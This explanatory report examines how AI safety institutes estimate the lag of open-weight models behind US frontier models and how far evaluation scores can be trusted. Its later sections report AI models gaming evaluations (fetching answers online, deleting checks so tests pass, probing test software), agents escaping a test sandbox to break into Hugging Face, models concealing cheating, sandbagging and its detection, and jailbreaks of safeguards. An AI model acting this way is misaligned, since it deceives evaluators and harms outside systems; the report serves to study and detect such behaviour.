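A model that solves a task half the time has odds of 1. With 200 more points, its odds rise to 10^0.5, or about 3.16, which is a 76% chance of success. With 400 more points, its odds rise to 10, which is a 91% chance. On a task that the model solves 5% of the time, 400 more points would raise its chance to about 34%.

The models don't all have to take the same tests. An exam board can compare students who sat different exams if some students sat both, and CAISI likewise includes older benchmarks to link older models with new ones. This partly answers an objection in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), which calls it a mistake to measure models from every period with one fixed set of benchmarks. But the link is weak if few models took both old and new tests, or if nearly all of those that did got full marks on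 the old ones.

The formula also assumes that a stronger model is stronger at everything by the same factor. NIST gives GPT-5.5 a score of 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, a score of 800. That gap implies that GPT-5.5 has 14 times the odds of success on every task. Calculated from the published percentages, GPT-5.5's odds were about five times as high as V4 Pro's on hacking challenges but only 1.5 times as high on the software problems in SWE-Bench Verified. Ratios for whole benchmarks should be smaller than 14, because a benchmark mixes tasks that both models solve with tasks that neither can. Still, the difference between five and 1.5 suggests that V4 Pro is much further behind in some skills than in others, which a single score can't show.

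### Turning points into months

The simplest way to measure a model's lag is to find an earlier model with about the same ability. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier, so V4 Pro was about eight months behind.

CAISI also fits one straight line to the scores of successive American frontier models and another to the Chinese ones. A model counts as frontier if its score is higher than that of any earlier model from the same country. The lag is then the horizontal distance between the lines, or

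lag = points below the American line ÷ points the American line gains per month.

If the American line rose by 50 points a month, a model 400 points below it would be eight months behind. At that rate, NIST's 28-point margin of error for V4 Pro would change the lag by only about half a month, but the choice of tests can change it by much more.

When evaluators measure a model's lag by matching it to an earlier model, the lag doesn't depend on how good the newest American models are. V4 Pro would have matched GPT-5 whether GPT-5.5 had scored 1,260 or 1,000. After a sudden jump at the frontier, a model can therefore have a short lag and still score far below the best model.

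Something like this may have happened in late 2026. Tom's Hardware reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on an index by the company Artificial Analysis, while Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading Chinese model, scored 47. Yet Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Kimi K3.1 Pro only 93 days behind the earlier frontier and Amazon Ergo, another open-weight model, 177 days behind.

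An eight-month lag today also doesn't mean that the trailing model's successor will match today's best model in eight months. UK AISI says the lag it reports doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

### What the assessments found

NIST published the eight-month figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May 2026. The evaluation covered cyber security, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. V4 Pro scored at least 96% on all three mathematics tests, close to GPT-5.5. But on PortBench, CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, it scored 44% against GPT-5.5's 78%.

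Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, and CAISI completed its assessment on 8 July. CAISI found the model similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and similar in cyber ability to Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. CAISI didn't give a lag in months, but judging by the release dates, GLM-5.2 was about six months behind overall and four months behind in cyber security. GLM-5.2 refused most of the openly malicious cyber requests, but it didn't refuse any of the ten tasks that involved developing an attack on a piece of software step by step.

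UK AISI also found GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6 at all four difficulty levels of its own narrow cyber tasks. V4 Pro was comparable to Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On The Last Ones, the simulated company network, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. UK AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months. Its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had found a lag of six to ten months.

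The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 in July did not estimate how far it lagged behind the leading models. NIST reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, a test of developing attacks from known software flaws, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. In none of the 41 tasks did Kimi K3 achieve the most serious outcome, the ability to run code of its choice on the target. The most capable models did so in 20 tasks on average. CAISI based Kimi K3's cyber ability score on this one test, so the margin of error is wider than for other models.

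Kimi K3 also attacked The Last Ones, reaching step 17 of 32 on average and completing the attack in one of ten attempts. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps. UK AISI had earlier reported an average of 16 steps for Opus 4.6, which came out about five months before Kimi K3, suggesting a lag of about five months or a little less on this test. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* likewise concluded that the results fit UK AISI's range.

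In December 2025, UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had given a broader estimate that the gap had narrowed over two years to between four and eight months, though these figures came from outside data. Epoch AI, a research organisation, has since measured cyber skills with its own index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, a later model from Z.ai.

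| Source and date | Open-weight models | What the tests covered | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, internal tests | Released January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 months |
| UK AISI, December 2025 | Leading models generally | Outside data | 4 to 8 months |
| NIST, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five domains | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Four domains | About 6 months, from release dates |
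| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months, from release dates |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, undated | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Not limited to cyber | 93 days |

### Why the estimates differ

The result depends most on the choice of tests. On the tests that DeepSeek selected for its own technical report, V4 Pro was about as good as American models released two months earlier, but on the tests CAISI selected, it was eight months behind.

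Other selections produce even smaller gaps. In October 2026, The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that Chinese models trailed by 3%, based on scores of 81.1 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 83.4 for Anthropic's best model on the LiveBench benchmark. If these scores are percentages of tasks solved, the odds of solving a task differ by a factor of about 1.2, or less than 30 points on a scale like CAISI's.

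An open-weight model can even come first. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* describes a test by the Israeli company A Security in which V4.1 Flash found 93% of the planted weaknesses in each run and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash found 86%. Each test system had 14 weaknesses, so V4.1 Flash found 13 and Gemini found 12. The test included closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI, but none from Anthropic.

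Private tests tend to show a larger gap between models than familiar public ones. GLM-5.2 scored within six points of GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified but 36 points below it on PortBench. Developers may have tuned their models for the public test or trained them on web pages that contain the answers. But the two tests also require different work, and GLM-5.2 was far behind on ExploitBench too, which is public. Another possible explanation is that GLM-5.2 does well on short, familiar problems and badly on long, difficult ones.

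Another problem arises when a model has no good match. On The Last Ones, V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't the best cyber model at the time. V4 Pro's lag on that range must be at least seven months and could be much longer. UK AISI leaves this result out of its headline figure of four to seven months. It considers the ranges weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has fewer of them.

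Missing results cause a similar difficulty. CAISI used item response theory to estimate V4 Pro's score on one set of hacking challenges from its results on a subset of them. The method predicts a model's results on some tasks from its results on others by assuming that one ability explains them all, so the estimate is only as good as that assumption.

CAISI's two overall lags aren't directly comparable either. The DeepSeek evaluation gave abstract reasoning a fifth of the total weight and tested it with ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 Pro scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%. The GLM-5.2 assessment used 15 benchmarks, but not ARC-AGI-2. Some of the apparent improvement from eight months to six may come from dropping a test on which Chinese models did badly.

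The lag would probably be shorter if evaluators gave each model the same amount of money instead of the same number of tokens. UK AISI estimates that a full run on The Last Ones costs roughly $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. The price of one Opus 4.6 run would pay for about 70 V4 Pro runs, though repetition won't help if the model gets stuck at the same step each time.

### Does CAISI's role bias the result?

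In *China is falling behind in the AI race*, The Decoder wrote of the DeepSeek evaluation that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda". It pointed out that CAISI's chart shows the gap between American and Chinese models widening, while the Artificial Analysis index shows it holding fairly steady.

The concern is reasonable. CAISI belongs to a department that wants American AI to lead, and Lutnick used its first DeepSeek report to advertise that lead. CAISI could produce a convenient lag just by choosing the right tests, without falsifying any results.

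The disagreement about whether the gap is widening is weaker evidence of bias, because the two charts may use different scales. If the best Chinese and American models score 50% and 60% one year, and 85% and 95% the next, the gap is ten percentage points both times. On CAISI's scale, it grows from about 70 points to about 210, because a model that fails 5% of tasks is much more reliable than one that fails 15%.

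NIST says that CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance and didn't select them by their results. To test the Chinese models fairly, CAISI downloaded their weights, used the developers' recommended settings and reproduced some of the developers' own scores to check for errors. For the mathematics tests in the GLM-5.2 assessment, it used a prompt from Z.ai, and scores were 5% to 10% lower without it. Dropping ARC-AGI-2 probably made GLM-5.2 look better, so bias against the model is unlikely to explain that choice.

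Outsiders can check much of this. CAISI publishes its formula, the scores on each current benchmark, the token limits and the name of the scaffold, and anyone with enough computing power can run the open-weight models on the public tests. Outsiders can't repeat PortBench or test the American models with their safeguards off, as CAISI did. The GLM-5.2 assessment shows the model's ability score only on a chart. In May, NIST promised a more detailed account of the method "in the near future", but the explanation in the July assessment fits on one page.

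The best check is whether evaluators with different interests get the same answer. UK AISI, which has no mandate to measure America's lead, used different tasks from CAISI and matched GLM-5.2 with the same model. The two institutes work closely together, so they aren't fully independent, but the four-month lag on narrow cyber tasks seems fairly reliable. CAISI's estimates of the overall lag have less support because they depend on how much weight each skill gets.

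### What the scores gain and lose without people

Comparing models with each other is fast. CAISI assessed GLM-5.2 within 22 days of its release, and the joint assessment of Kimi K3 took a week. Evaluators don't have to find experts, pay them or keep them from secretly using AI. They also don't run out of people to compare a model with, as SecureBio did when GPT-5.5 beat every virologist who had taken the test.

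The tests can still become too easy. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, every model listed scored at least 95% on all three mathematics tests, and GLM-5.2 beat the much stronger Mythos Preview on one of them.

The greater drawback is that an ability score doesn't measure a model against people. CAISI could add 1,000 points to every model's ability and every task's difficulty, and the formula would predict the same results. Readers therefore can't tell from V4 Pro's score of 800 whether the model is as good as a student or a professor.

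Evaluators could give people the same tests as models and score both on one scale. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tries this but calls a single scale for humans and AI "arguably quite objectionable". Some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for models, so no single order of difficulty suits both. The post's alternative is to estimate four abilities for each test-taker instead of one.

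CAISI's own research found a similar mismatch. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* describes an analysis of 22 models' results on GPQA-Diamond, the hardest part of the science test GPQA. Questions that their writers had labelled expert level were, at the median, about as hard for the models as those labelled hard for undergraduates. NIST notes that the labels may be wrong even for people. Either way, a rising ability score doesn't mean that a model is moving from undergraduate to expert level.

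A lag between models can still give some indication of how AI compares with people if the older model was tested against them. In RAND's follow-up to its hacking trial, Claude Code, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6, solved challenges that nearly all the human participants had failed. If GLM-5.2 is as capable as Opus 4.6 at hacking, people may have been able to download a model that gives similar help since June 2026. Someone would have to run GLM-5.2 on the same challenges to check, because two models with the same average score can succeed at different tasks.

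The lags don't justify the same conclusion about biology. CAISI's ability scores include general science questions, but its test of sensitive biological questions measures whether a model answers and in how much detail, and doesn't check whether the answer is right. UK AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other skills from its cyber results. Neither institute's 2026 assessments show how far open-weight models trail in the laboratory knowledge on which UK AISI compares models with PhD-level experts.

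## Checks on whether a model's score can be trusted

A model's score can be too low because the evaluators gave it poor tools or too few tokens, or because the model deliberately underperformed. It can be too high because the model found the answers or exploited a flaw in the marking. UK AISI and CAISI have looked for these errors in their own tests. In cyber security, underestimates seem to have been the bigger problem so far, but cheating is getting harder to rule out.

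### Two weeks of work on a scaffold

Elicitation is the effort evaluators make to draw out a model's best performance. To see how much it matters, UK AISI spent two weeks improving the scaffold around a leading model. It rewrote the model's instructions, improved the tool for issuing commands and changed how the agent handled long tasks. The model stayed the same, but its success rate on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The new scaffold also reached 25% success with about 13% of the tokens the old one needed.

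For comparison, the best models' success rate on apprentice tasks rose by about 40 points between early 2024 and late 2025, or roughly two points a month. If the tasks are comparable, two weeks of engineering raised the success rate about as much as five months of new models did.

The true gain may be a little smaller than reported. UK AISI writes in the main text that it measured the improvement on its "development set", but in the chart caption that it tuned the scaffold on a separate development set. If the engineers tuned and measured on the same tasks, some of the gain might not carry over to new ones.

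UK AISI saw a similar effect on SWE-bench, a public set of software problems. In late 2024, the best outside scaffolds raised the leading model's average success rate by almost 40%. This gain has since shrunk, perhaps because scaffolds matter less now, the test has become too easy, or scaffold builders need time to catch up with new models.

Most published cyber scores are probably underestimates. UK AISI says it often can't fine-tune the models it tests (train them further on a particular kind of task), doesn't give them as much computing power as possible and doesn't always build a scaffold for each one. An attacker could spend months on all three. A success achieved without cheating shows that a model can do a task, but a model that fails may still be able to do it with a better setup.

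### How many tokens are enough?

Allowing a model more tokens also raises its scores, though not on every test. In UK AISI's study of computing budgets, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on software tasks by about 25%. No model completed The Last Ones, the simulated company network, with fewer than 30 million tokens. But on HealthBench, a set of healthcare questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. Extra tokens seem to help most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running a program.

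A model that runs out of tokens would not necessarily score higher with more, so evaluators have to raise the limit and see whether the score goes up. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that several national institutes ran together in 2025 on two unnamed open models. One model, Model E, hit the limit of 2.5 million tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts at Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges. Doubling the limit hardly helped, because the model often kept repeating a plan that had already failed.

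A fair contest between models and people needs a stated budget on both sides. The $2 or so that 2.5 million tokens cost with Claude Opus 4.6 would pay an expert on $100 an hour for just over a minute. A model that fails a 12-hour task on that budget has hardly been given the chance that the expert had. The invented figures below show how the winner can depend on the budget:

| Budget per task | Model's success rate | Expert's time at $100 an hour | Expert's success rate |
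|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 50% | 30 minutes | 15% |
| $1,000 | 60% | 10 hours | 55% |
| $5,000 | 62% | 50 hours | 75% |

The model beats experts in the first two rows but not in the third. Money is one reasonable measure, but a network defender may care more about how many hours an attack takes. METR still sees value in including people because comparisons with human ability help evaluators judge how a model will do on entirely new tasks.

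UK AISI now tests frontier models at several budgets, including very large ones for the hardest tasks. It is also trying to find the smallest budget that gives an informative result, by checking whether increasing a model's budget still lets it solve harder tasks.

*Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* (2026) describes a full evaluation with five runs on each of 107 tasks and a limit of 50 million tokens per run. This could use up to 26.75 billion tokens, which would cost about $23,000 at the price of Opus 4.6. In the paper, 20 runs cut off at 1 million tokens were enough to tell successive generations of models apart. But short runs predict poorly which new tasks a new model will solve, and those tasks are often the ones that matter most to a security official.

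### Agents that looked up the answers

A success rate shows how often a model reached the right result, but not how. To find out how, evaluators read the transcript, a log of the agent's instructions, reasoning and actions. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* explains that UK AISI increasingly uses transcripts alongside success rates, partly because a success rate alone doesn't show whether more engineering would help.

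In December 2025, CAISI published a review of transcripts from its earlier tests. It used language models to search for cheating, and people confirmed each case of successful cheating it reported. On 40 Cybench challenges, it found three cases in which GPT-5 solved a challenge by finding the flag or a walkthrough online, and one in which OpenAI's o3 did so. The challenges came from past competitions, whose participants often publish their solutions.

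The effect on GPT-5's score depends on the number of attempts, which CAISI says varied between models. Three false successes would add 7.5 percentage points with one attempt per challenge, but only 0.75 with ten. CAISI found no false successes by DeepSeek's or Alibaba's models, so leaving the cheating uncorrected would have made the American lead look slightly larger than it was.

The review also found models that satisfied the automatic marking without doing the task:

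- On SWE-bench Verified, o4-mini passed five of 498 tasks with code that got through the tests but didn't properly fix the problem, for example by removing a check. This added about one percentage point to its score. In two other cases, o3 looked up a newer version of the software that already contained the fix.
- On CVE-Bench, models had to exploit a specified flaw to cause a particular effect on a server. Several found another way to cause the effect, and GPT-4o simply overloaded one server until it stopped responding.

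CVE-Bench was the more serious case because CAISI's version had only 15 tasks. At least three of them had a loophole that several models found. A model that used the loophole in all three tasks every time could raise its score by up to 20 percentage points without exploiting any of the specified flaws.

Unsuccessful attempts were much more common. Every model tried to guess a flag on at least one Cybench challenge, but none guessed correctly. These attempts didn't raise any scores, but they suggest that cheating could become more common as models get better at it.

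CAISI has since taken its coding tests offline and limited internet use in cyber tests to installing software and visiting approved websites, according to its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*. Cutting off the internet completely could make cyber scores too low, because models also use it legitimately, for instance to read documentation.

It also rewrote unclear rules. The old instructions for CVE-Bench banned looking up "additional vulnerability details". The new ones let a model download and inspect the target's source code, as a human researcher would, but not look up analyses of the flaw. They also warn that causing the required effect in any other way counts as a failure.

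CAISI recommends giving several language models the intended solution and having them read each transcript to catch cheating that gets past these measures. The first versions of these tools should flag too much, since people can discard false alarms but can't review cases the models didn't flag. CAISI and UK AISI later contributed to a joint paper on building such tools, according to CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*.

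### Cheating that affects the result

In July 2026, UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model it had checked sometimes tried to cheat in its cyber tests. Some searched the internet for solutions, while others attacked systems outside the test or probed the testing software for the answer. A model's ability was not clearly linked to how often it tried to cheat.

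The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models tested tried to cheat, with GPT-5.4 doing so at a rate of 14.1%. If all of GPT-5.4's attempts had succeeded undetected, they could have added up to 14 points to its score. UK AISI says its automated monitor may miss some cases, so the true rate could be higher.

As far as the institute knows, no successful cheating has affected its published results, because its staff manually review transcripts for every capability evaluation it publishes. However, the reviewers could still have missed some cheating.

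Evaluators who do find cheating must decide how to count it. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at two-hour tasks. It solves 60 honestly, cheats on 20 and fails 20. Using the time-horizon formula with the β of 0.86 from the earlier example, the three obvious choices give very different results:

| How evaluators count cheating | Success rate | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 60% | 3.2 hours |
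| Leave it out | 75% | 7.2 hours |
| As success | 80% | 10.0 hours |

It isn't clear how to score tasks on which a model cheated. Counting them as failures is the natural choice for judging whether the model followed the rules, but it may understate the model's ability, since it might have solved some of them without cheating. Counting them as successes can credit the model with skills it doesn't have.

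According to UK AISI, cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR said the time-horizon figures it published in June 2026 were not robust.

In a more extreme case that summer, models in one of OpenAI's internal cyber evaluations escaped their isolated test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. They obtained information that helped them cheat, according to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS. The break-in was strong evidence of hacking ability, but it made the original test score meaningless.

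UK AISI had a smaller incident when it accidentally set a model an impossible task. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing system. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

Asking models whether they cheated isn't enough, because they didn't consistently admit to it and described it as wrong less than half the time. UK AISI therefore combines its monitor with manual review, which delays its results. It worries that pressure to publish quickly could leave too little time for these checks. According to its index of posts, UK AISI also reported security changes to its test environment in October 2026.

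### Leaked questions and secret tests

Blocking the internet during a test doesn't help if the answers are already in a model's training data, as may be the case with GPQA.

A simple formula shows how much leaked questions can matter. If a share c of the questions has leaked and the model gets all of those right, then

observed score = c + (1 − c) × true score.

If a model's true score is 50% but it has memorised the answers to a fifth of the questions because they leaked, its observed score is 60%. The experts probably haven't memorised those answers, so their baseline doesn't change and the model's lead over them looks larger than it is.

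To reduce such leaks, Irregular keeps the design of its short cyber tasks private and avoids overlap with public challenges. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* argues that this limits memorisation and often shows a model's ability more clearly than public tests do.

Secrecy prevents replication and makes a test's faults harder to find. CAISI's version of CVE-Bench was partly private and still had loopholes. On SWE-bench, by contrast, users discovered that models could find later fixes in the software's stored history. The benchmark's website hosts transcripts, so people could check how much this had affected earlier results.

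CAISI suggests publishing transcripts from a representative subset of tasks and keeping the rest secret. If that isn't possible, evaluators can publish the test settings and explain how they looked for cheating. A public subset also allows a rough check for leaks. If a model scored 80% on 50 public tasks and 60% on 50 equally hard secret ones, the gap would be about 2.2 standard errors, which would be a good reason to suspect a leak, though chance could still explain it.

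UK AISI could publish harmless samples of its biology questions without revealing the dangerous ones. Outsiders still couldn't check the headline score, but they could judge the quality of the questions and marking.

### Models that hold back

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. A model that sandbagged only on dangerous tasks could hide an important skill without its average score falling much. For example, UK AISI's set of 70 cyber tasks includes eight at expert level. A model that could solve all 70 but deliberately failed those eight would still score 89% and would appear to have no expert-level skill.

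UK AISI confirmed that even open-weight models several generations behind the frontier could subtly underperform when told to. It then searched more than 2,700 transcripts from its past tests for models doing so unprompted, and found none in which a model reasoned "out loud" about underperforming.

Finding no cases in 2,700 transcripts means, by a standard rule of thumb, the true rate is probably below 3 ÷ 2,700, or about 0.11%. This assumes the monitor recognises every case. If it recognised only one in ten, the limit would be about 1.1%. The search is therefore good evidence that the models tested rarely sandbagged when their written reasoning would have shown it, but much weaker evidence about sandbagging that leaves no trace there.

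Evidence from 2026 makes this gap more worrying. In UK AISI's study of cheating, the models' written reasoning often omitted the cheating, and Claude Opus 4.7 rarely produced any written reasoning for the action in question. Cheating to raise a score is different from deliberately lowering one, but a monitor that relies on written reasoning could miss both.

Models may also behave differently if they realise they are being tested. UK AISI saw this in a few of its 2,700 transcripts, but doesn't say whether it raised or lowered the scores. In April 2026, it reported an experiment with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, inside an isolated environment on its research platform. Despite the institute's initial countermeasures, the agent identified UK AISI by name and inferred the identity of one of its human operators. The experiment suggests that evaluators can't count on hiding a test from a capable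 agent, but it didn't measure whether the agent's performance changed.

To detect sandbagging, UK AISI has mainly tried monitors that read a model's outputs and reasoning, and classifiers trained to recognise signs of sandbagging in the model's internal activity. On small models, the classifiers worked well at all levels of difficulty, while the monitors got worse as tasks got harder. On a larger model using tools, both became less accurate. Sandbagging is hard to detect partly because deliberate failures can look like honest mistakes, which are more common on hard tasks.

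UK AISI has since compared ten detection methods, and it continues to study how models could defeat its monitors. For its cheating study, it didn't have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5, so it couldn't include them in that part of the analysis. Developers could help by routinely giving government testers this access.

### Several institutes run the same tests

Independent replication is one of the best checks on a score, but it is rare. National institutes have tried to learn by running tests together. In November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot test of an open Llama model for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The network's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) describes a second exercise, which examined whether results changed with the language of the test.

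The third exercise, in 2025, is the most useful for understanding cyber scores. Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested Models E and F on Cybench and on Intercode, an easier set of 79 hacking tasks. They began with the same settings, and each then changed different ones. The exercise was therefore better at showing which settings matter than at showing how much two institutes' scores would differ on an identical test.

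| What changed | What happened |
|---|---|
| Randomness of the model's output | Higher settings lowered Model E's scores but hardly affected Model F |
| Token limit, from 2.5 million to 5 million | Almost no extra successes |
| Wording of the agent's instructions | No statistically significant effect |
| Removing one of the agent's tools | Slightly lower scores and far more tokens used |
| Number of attempts per task | Less uncertainty up to about five attempts, then little change |

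Temperature, the setting that controls randomness, had the clearest effect. Model E's average score on Intercode was about 39% lower at the highest temperature than at the lowest, even though the model tried many more different actions. Temperature affected Model F less, possibly because other settings limited the variety of its output. Institutes that use different temperatures could therefore disagree more about Model E than about Model F.

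The report is inconsistent about which model got worse at higher temperatures. It names Model E in its detailed analysis but Model F in its key findings. UK AISI's summary, *International joint testing exercise*, also names Model F. The detailed results support Model E, so the key findings probably have the names the wrong way round.

Faulty tasks may have mattered as much as the settings. Seah and colleagues found signs of a technical fault in 40% of Model F's failed attempts on Intercode and 13% of Model E's. One task gave the wrong file name, which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail.

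These faults could have changed which model looked better. In one comparison on Intercode, Model E scored about 68% and Model F about 57%. If every attempt with a possible fault had succeeded, Model E would have scored about 72% and Model F about 74%. This is an extreme assumption, because the search for faults also counted messages such as "timeout", which can appear when the agent itself chooses a slow method. Even so, evaluators would need to check the failed attempts before relying on Model E's 11-point lead.

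Evaluators can run the same benchmark with different settings without noticing. CAISI learned from other evaluators' published transcripts that they ran SWE-bench Verified without internet access, while it had been running the benchmark with access. The benchmark's documentation didn't clearly say which was correct. CAISI now recommends that benchmark developers specify the tools, internet access and rules every model should have.

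The institutes concluded from the 2025 exercise that evaluators should try different settings on a few tasks before the full test, set the token limit above the point where extra tokens stop helping, and check that every task can be completed. UK AISI's account of the network's later work in Seoul also covers how to make results comparable, improve elicitation and keep logs that help evaluators find faults.

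## How test results become judgements of risk

No test in the earlier sections measures how likely an attack is. Officials and companies have to infer that from what models can do, and the inference needs three assumptions:

- The tested skill was what had been stopping people from causing harm.
- Someone with bad intent can get that skill out of the model despite its safeguards.
- The person can overcome the other obstacles.

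A simplified formula shows how these combine:

increase in the chance of success = a × (k₁ − k₀) × r.

Here k₀ is an attacker's chance of getting the knowledge right without the model, and k₁ is the chance with it. The chance of getting past the safeguards is a, and the chance of overcoming everything else is r. The expert baseline doesn't appear in the formula because the risk depends on how much the model adds to what the attacker already knows.

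Suppose that 20% of non-experts can write a feasible protocol without a model and 54% can with one, as in the earlier example based on UK AISI's odds ratio, and that half of attackers get past the safeguards:

| Chance of overcoming the other obstacles | Success without a model | Success with a model available | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18% | 33.3% | 15.3 |
| 10% | 2% | 3.7% | 1.7 |
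| 1% | 0.2% | 0.37% | 0.17 |

The model makes success 1.85 times as likely in every row, so it would be accurate to write that AI nearly doubles the chance of success. But the increase in percentage points is 90 times as large in the first row as in the last. The formula also leaves out people who would attempt an attack only if they had a model, and any help the model gives with the other obstacles.

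### A biology result

By the end of 2025, the best models scored just under 84% on UK AISI's biology troubleshooting questions, compared with 44% for experts. A lack of troubleshooting advice could well be an obstacle for someone working alone with no expert to ask. But in Active Site's laboratory trial that year, novices with models did little better than those without, so a lack of advice was probably not their main obstacle.

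The UK government press release on the *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes AI as helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work that was previously "out of reach". UK AISI's published laboratory findings have no control group, so they can't show whether non-experts could have done this work without AI.

The release is more useful on safeguards. UK AISI's testers could bypass the safeguards on every system they tried, but the time they needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. Several hours of specialist work is a real barrier to novices, who would benefit most from the troubleshooting advice. However, whoever finds a jailbreak can share it, and others can then use it with almost no effort until the developer fixes it.

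An attacker would also have to obtain materials, do weeks of physical work without attracting attention and turn the result into a weapon, none of which the question test measures. The 84% figure is good evidence that a model can replace one kind of expert advice, but it is not an estimate of r.

### A cyber result

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at UK AISI's expert-level cyber tasks. That month, two British ministers warned business leaders that the most serious attacks had long relied on a small number of highly skilled criminals, but that models were becoming able to do work that used to need rare expertise (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026, *AI cyber threats*). The law firm Wiggin reports that the ministers cited UK AISI's finding that Mythos was "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any earlier model.

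They state the first assumption openly, and it's plausible for the attacks they describe. It matters less for an attack that begins with a stolen password.

The second assumption was mostly false at the time, because Anthropic had given only selected users access to Mythos. The warning was about later models. If open-weight developers stayed four to seven months behind, they would match Mythos between August and November 2026.

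Cyber security differs most from biology on the third assumption. A model can do much of the remaining work itself, and a failed cyber attack costs less to repeat than a biological one. If a model had a 1% chance of breaking into any one company, 1,000 attempts would produce ten break-ins on average. At $168 each, the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy, those attempts would cost $168,000.

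Real attacks also provide some evidence. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs that there were more AI-assisted cyber attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. One of them forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says that the speed and nature of that attack suggested the attackers used AI tools, and that investigations were continuing. These reports don't show how many attackers would have succeeded without AI, or whether they used the skills that UK AISI tests.

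### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by independent experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and published in February, presents test scores alongside evidence of this kind. The experts warn that results from pre-release tests don't reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in the real world.

On biological and chemical weapons, they accept that models can give expert-level laboratory instructions. They note that several developers added safeguards in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that their models would help novices. But they find it hard to judge how much material obstacles still hold people back, the r in the formula. They discuss chemistry together with biology, although there is much less public evidence on chemistry.

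In cyber security, the assessment could cite actual misuse, since criminals and state-linked groups were already using AI in their operations. It left open whether attackers or defenders would benefit more. It was written before Mythos Preview and before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so its account of cyber capabilities is out of date. The uncertainty it reported about biology still seems right.

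### UK AISI's letter to the Prime Minister

UK AISI's two directors made a broader judgement on 29 November 2026 in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (De Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). They believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The government published the letter the next day.

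The letter is mainly about AI companies using AI to build their next models. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published with it, explains that faster AI research could bring forward the capabilities needed for cyber attacks or biological misuse, and leave evaluators too little time to measure them.

Much of the evidence for this comes from the companies. According to Inc. Russia, Claude did most of the work on 26% of Anthropic's research tasks in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. At OpenAI, the average researcher directed agents whose daily output equalled nearly six eight-hour working days, up from about half a day at the start of the year. This roughly twelvefold increase in output does not necessarily mean twelve times as much progress, because pointless experiments also count as output.

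UK AISI's own tests provide more independent evidence. IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* links the warning to the faster growth of the institute's cyber time horizon. But changes in method probably explain part of that acceleration, and a trend in hacking is only indirect evidence about AI research.

METR reviewed Anthropic from the outside and found that by October 2026 the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, a post by an OpenAI employee. Critics, including staff at rival companies, objected that Anthropic had redacted much of the data and that its spending on computing power had grown even faster. Extra computing power could explain some of the acceleration without any help from AI researchers.

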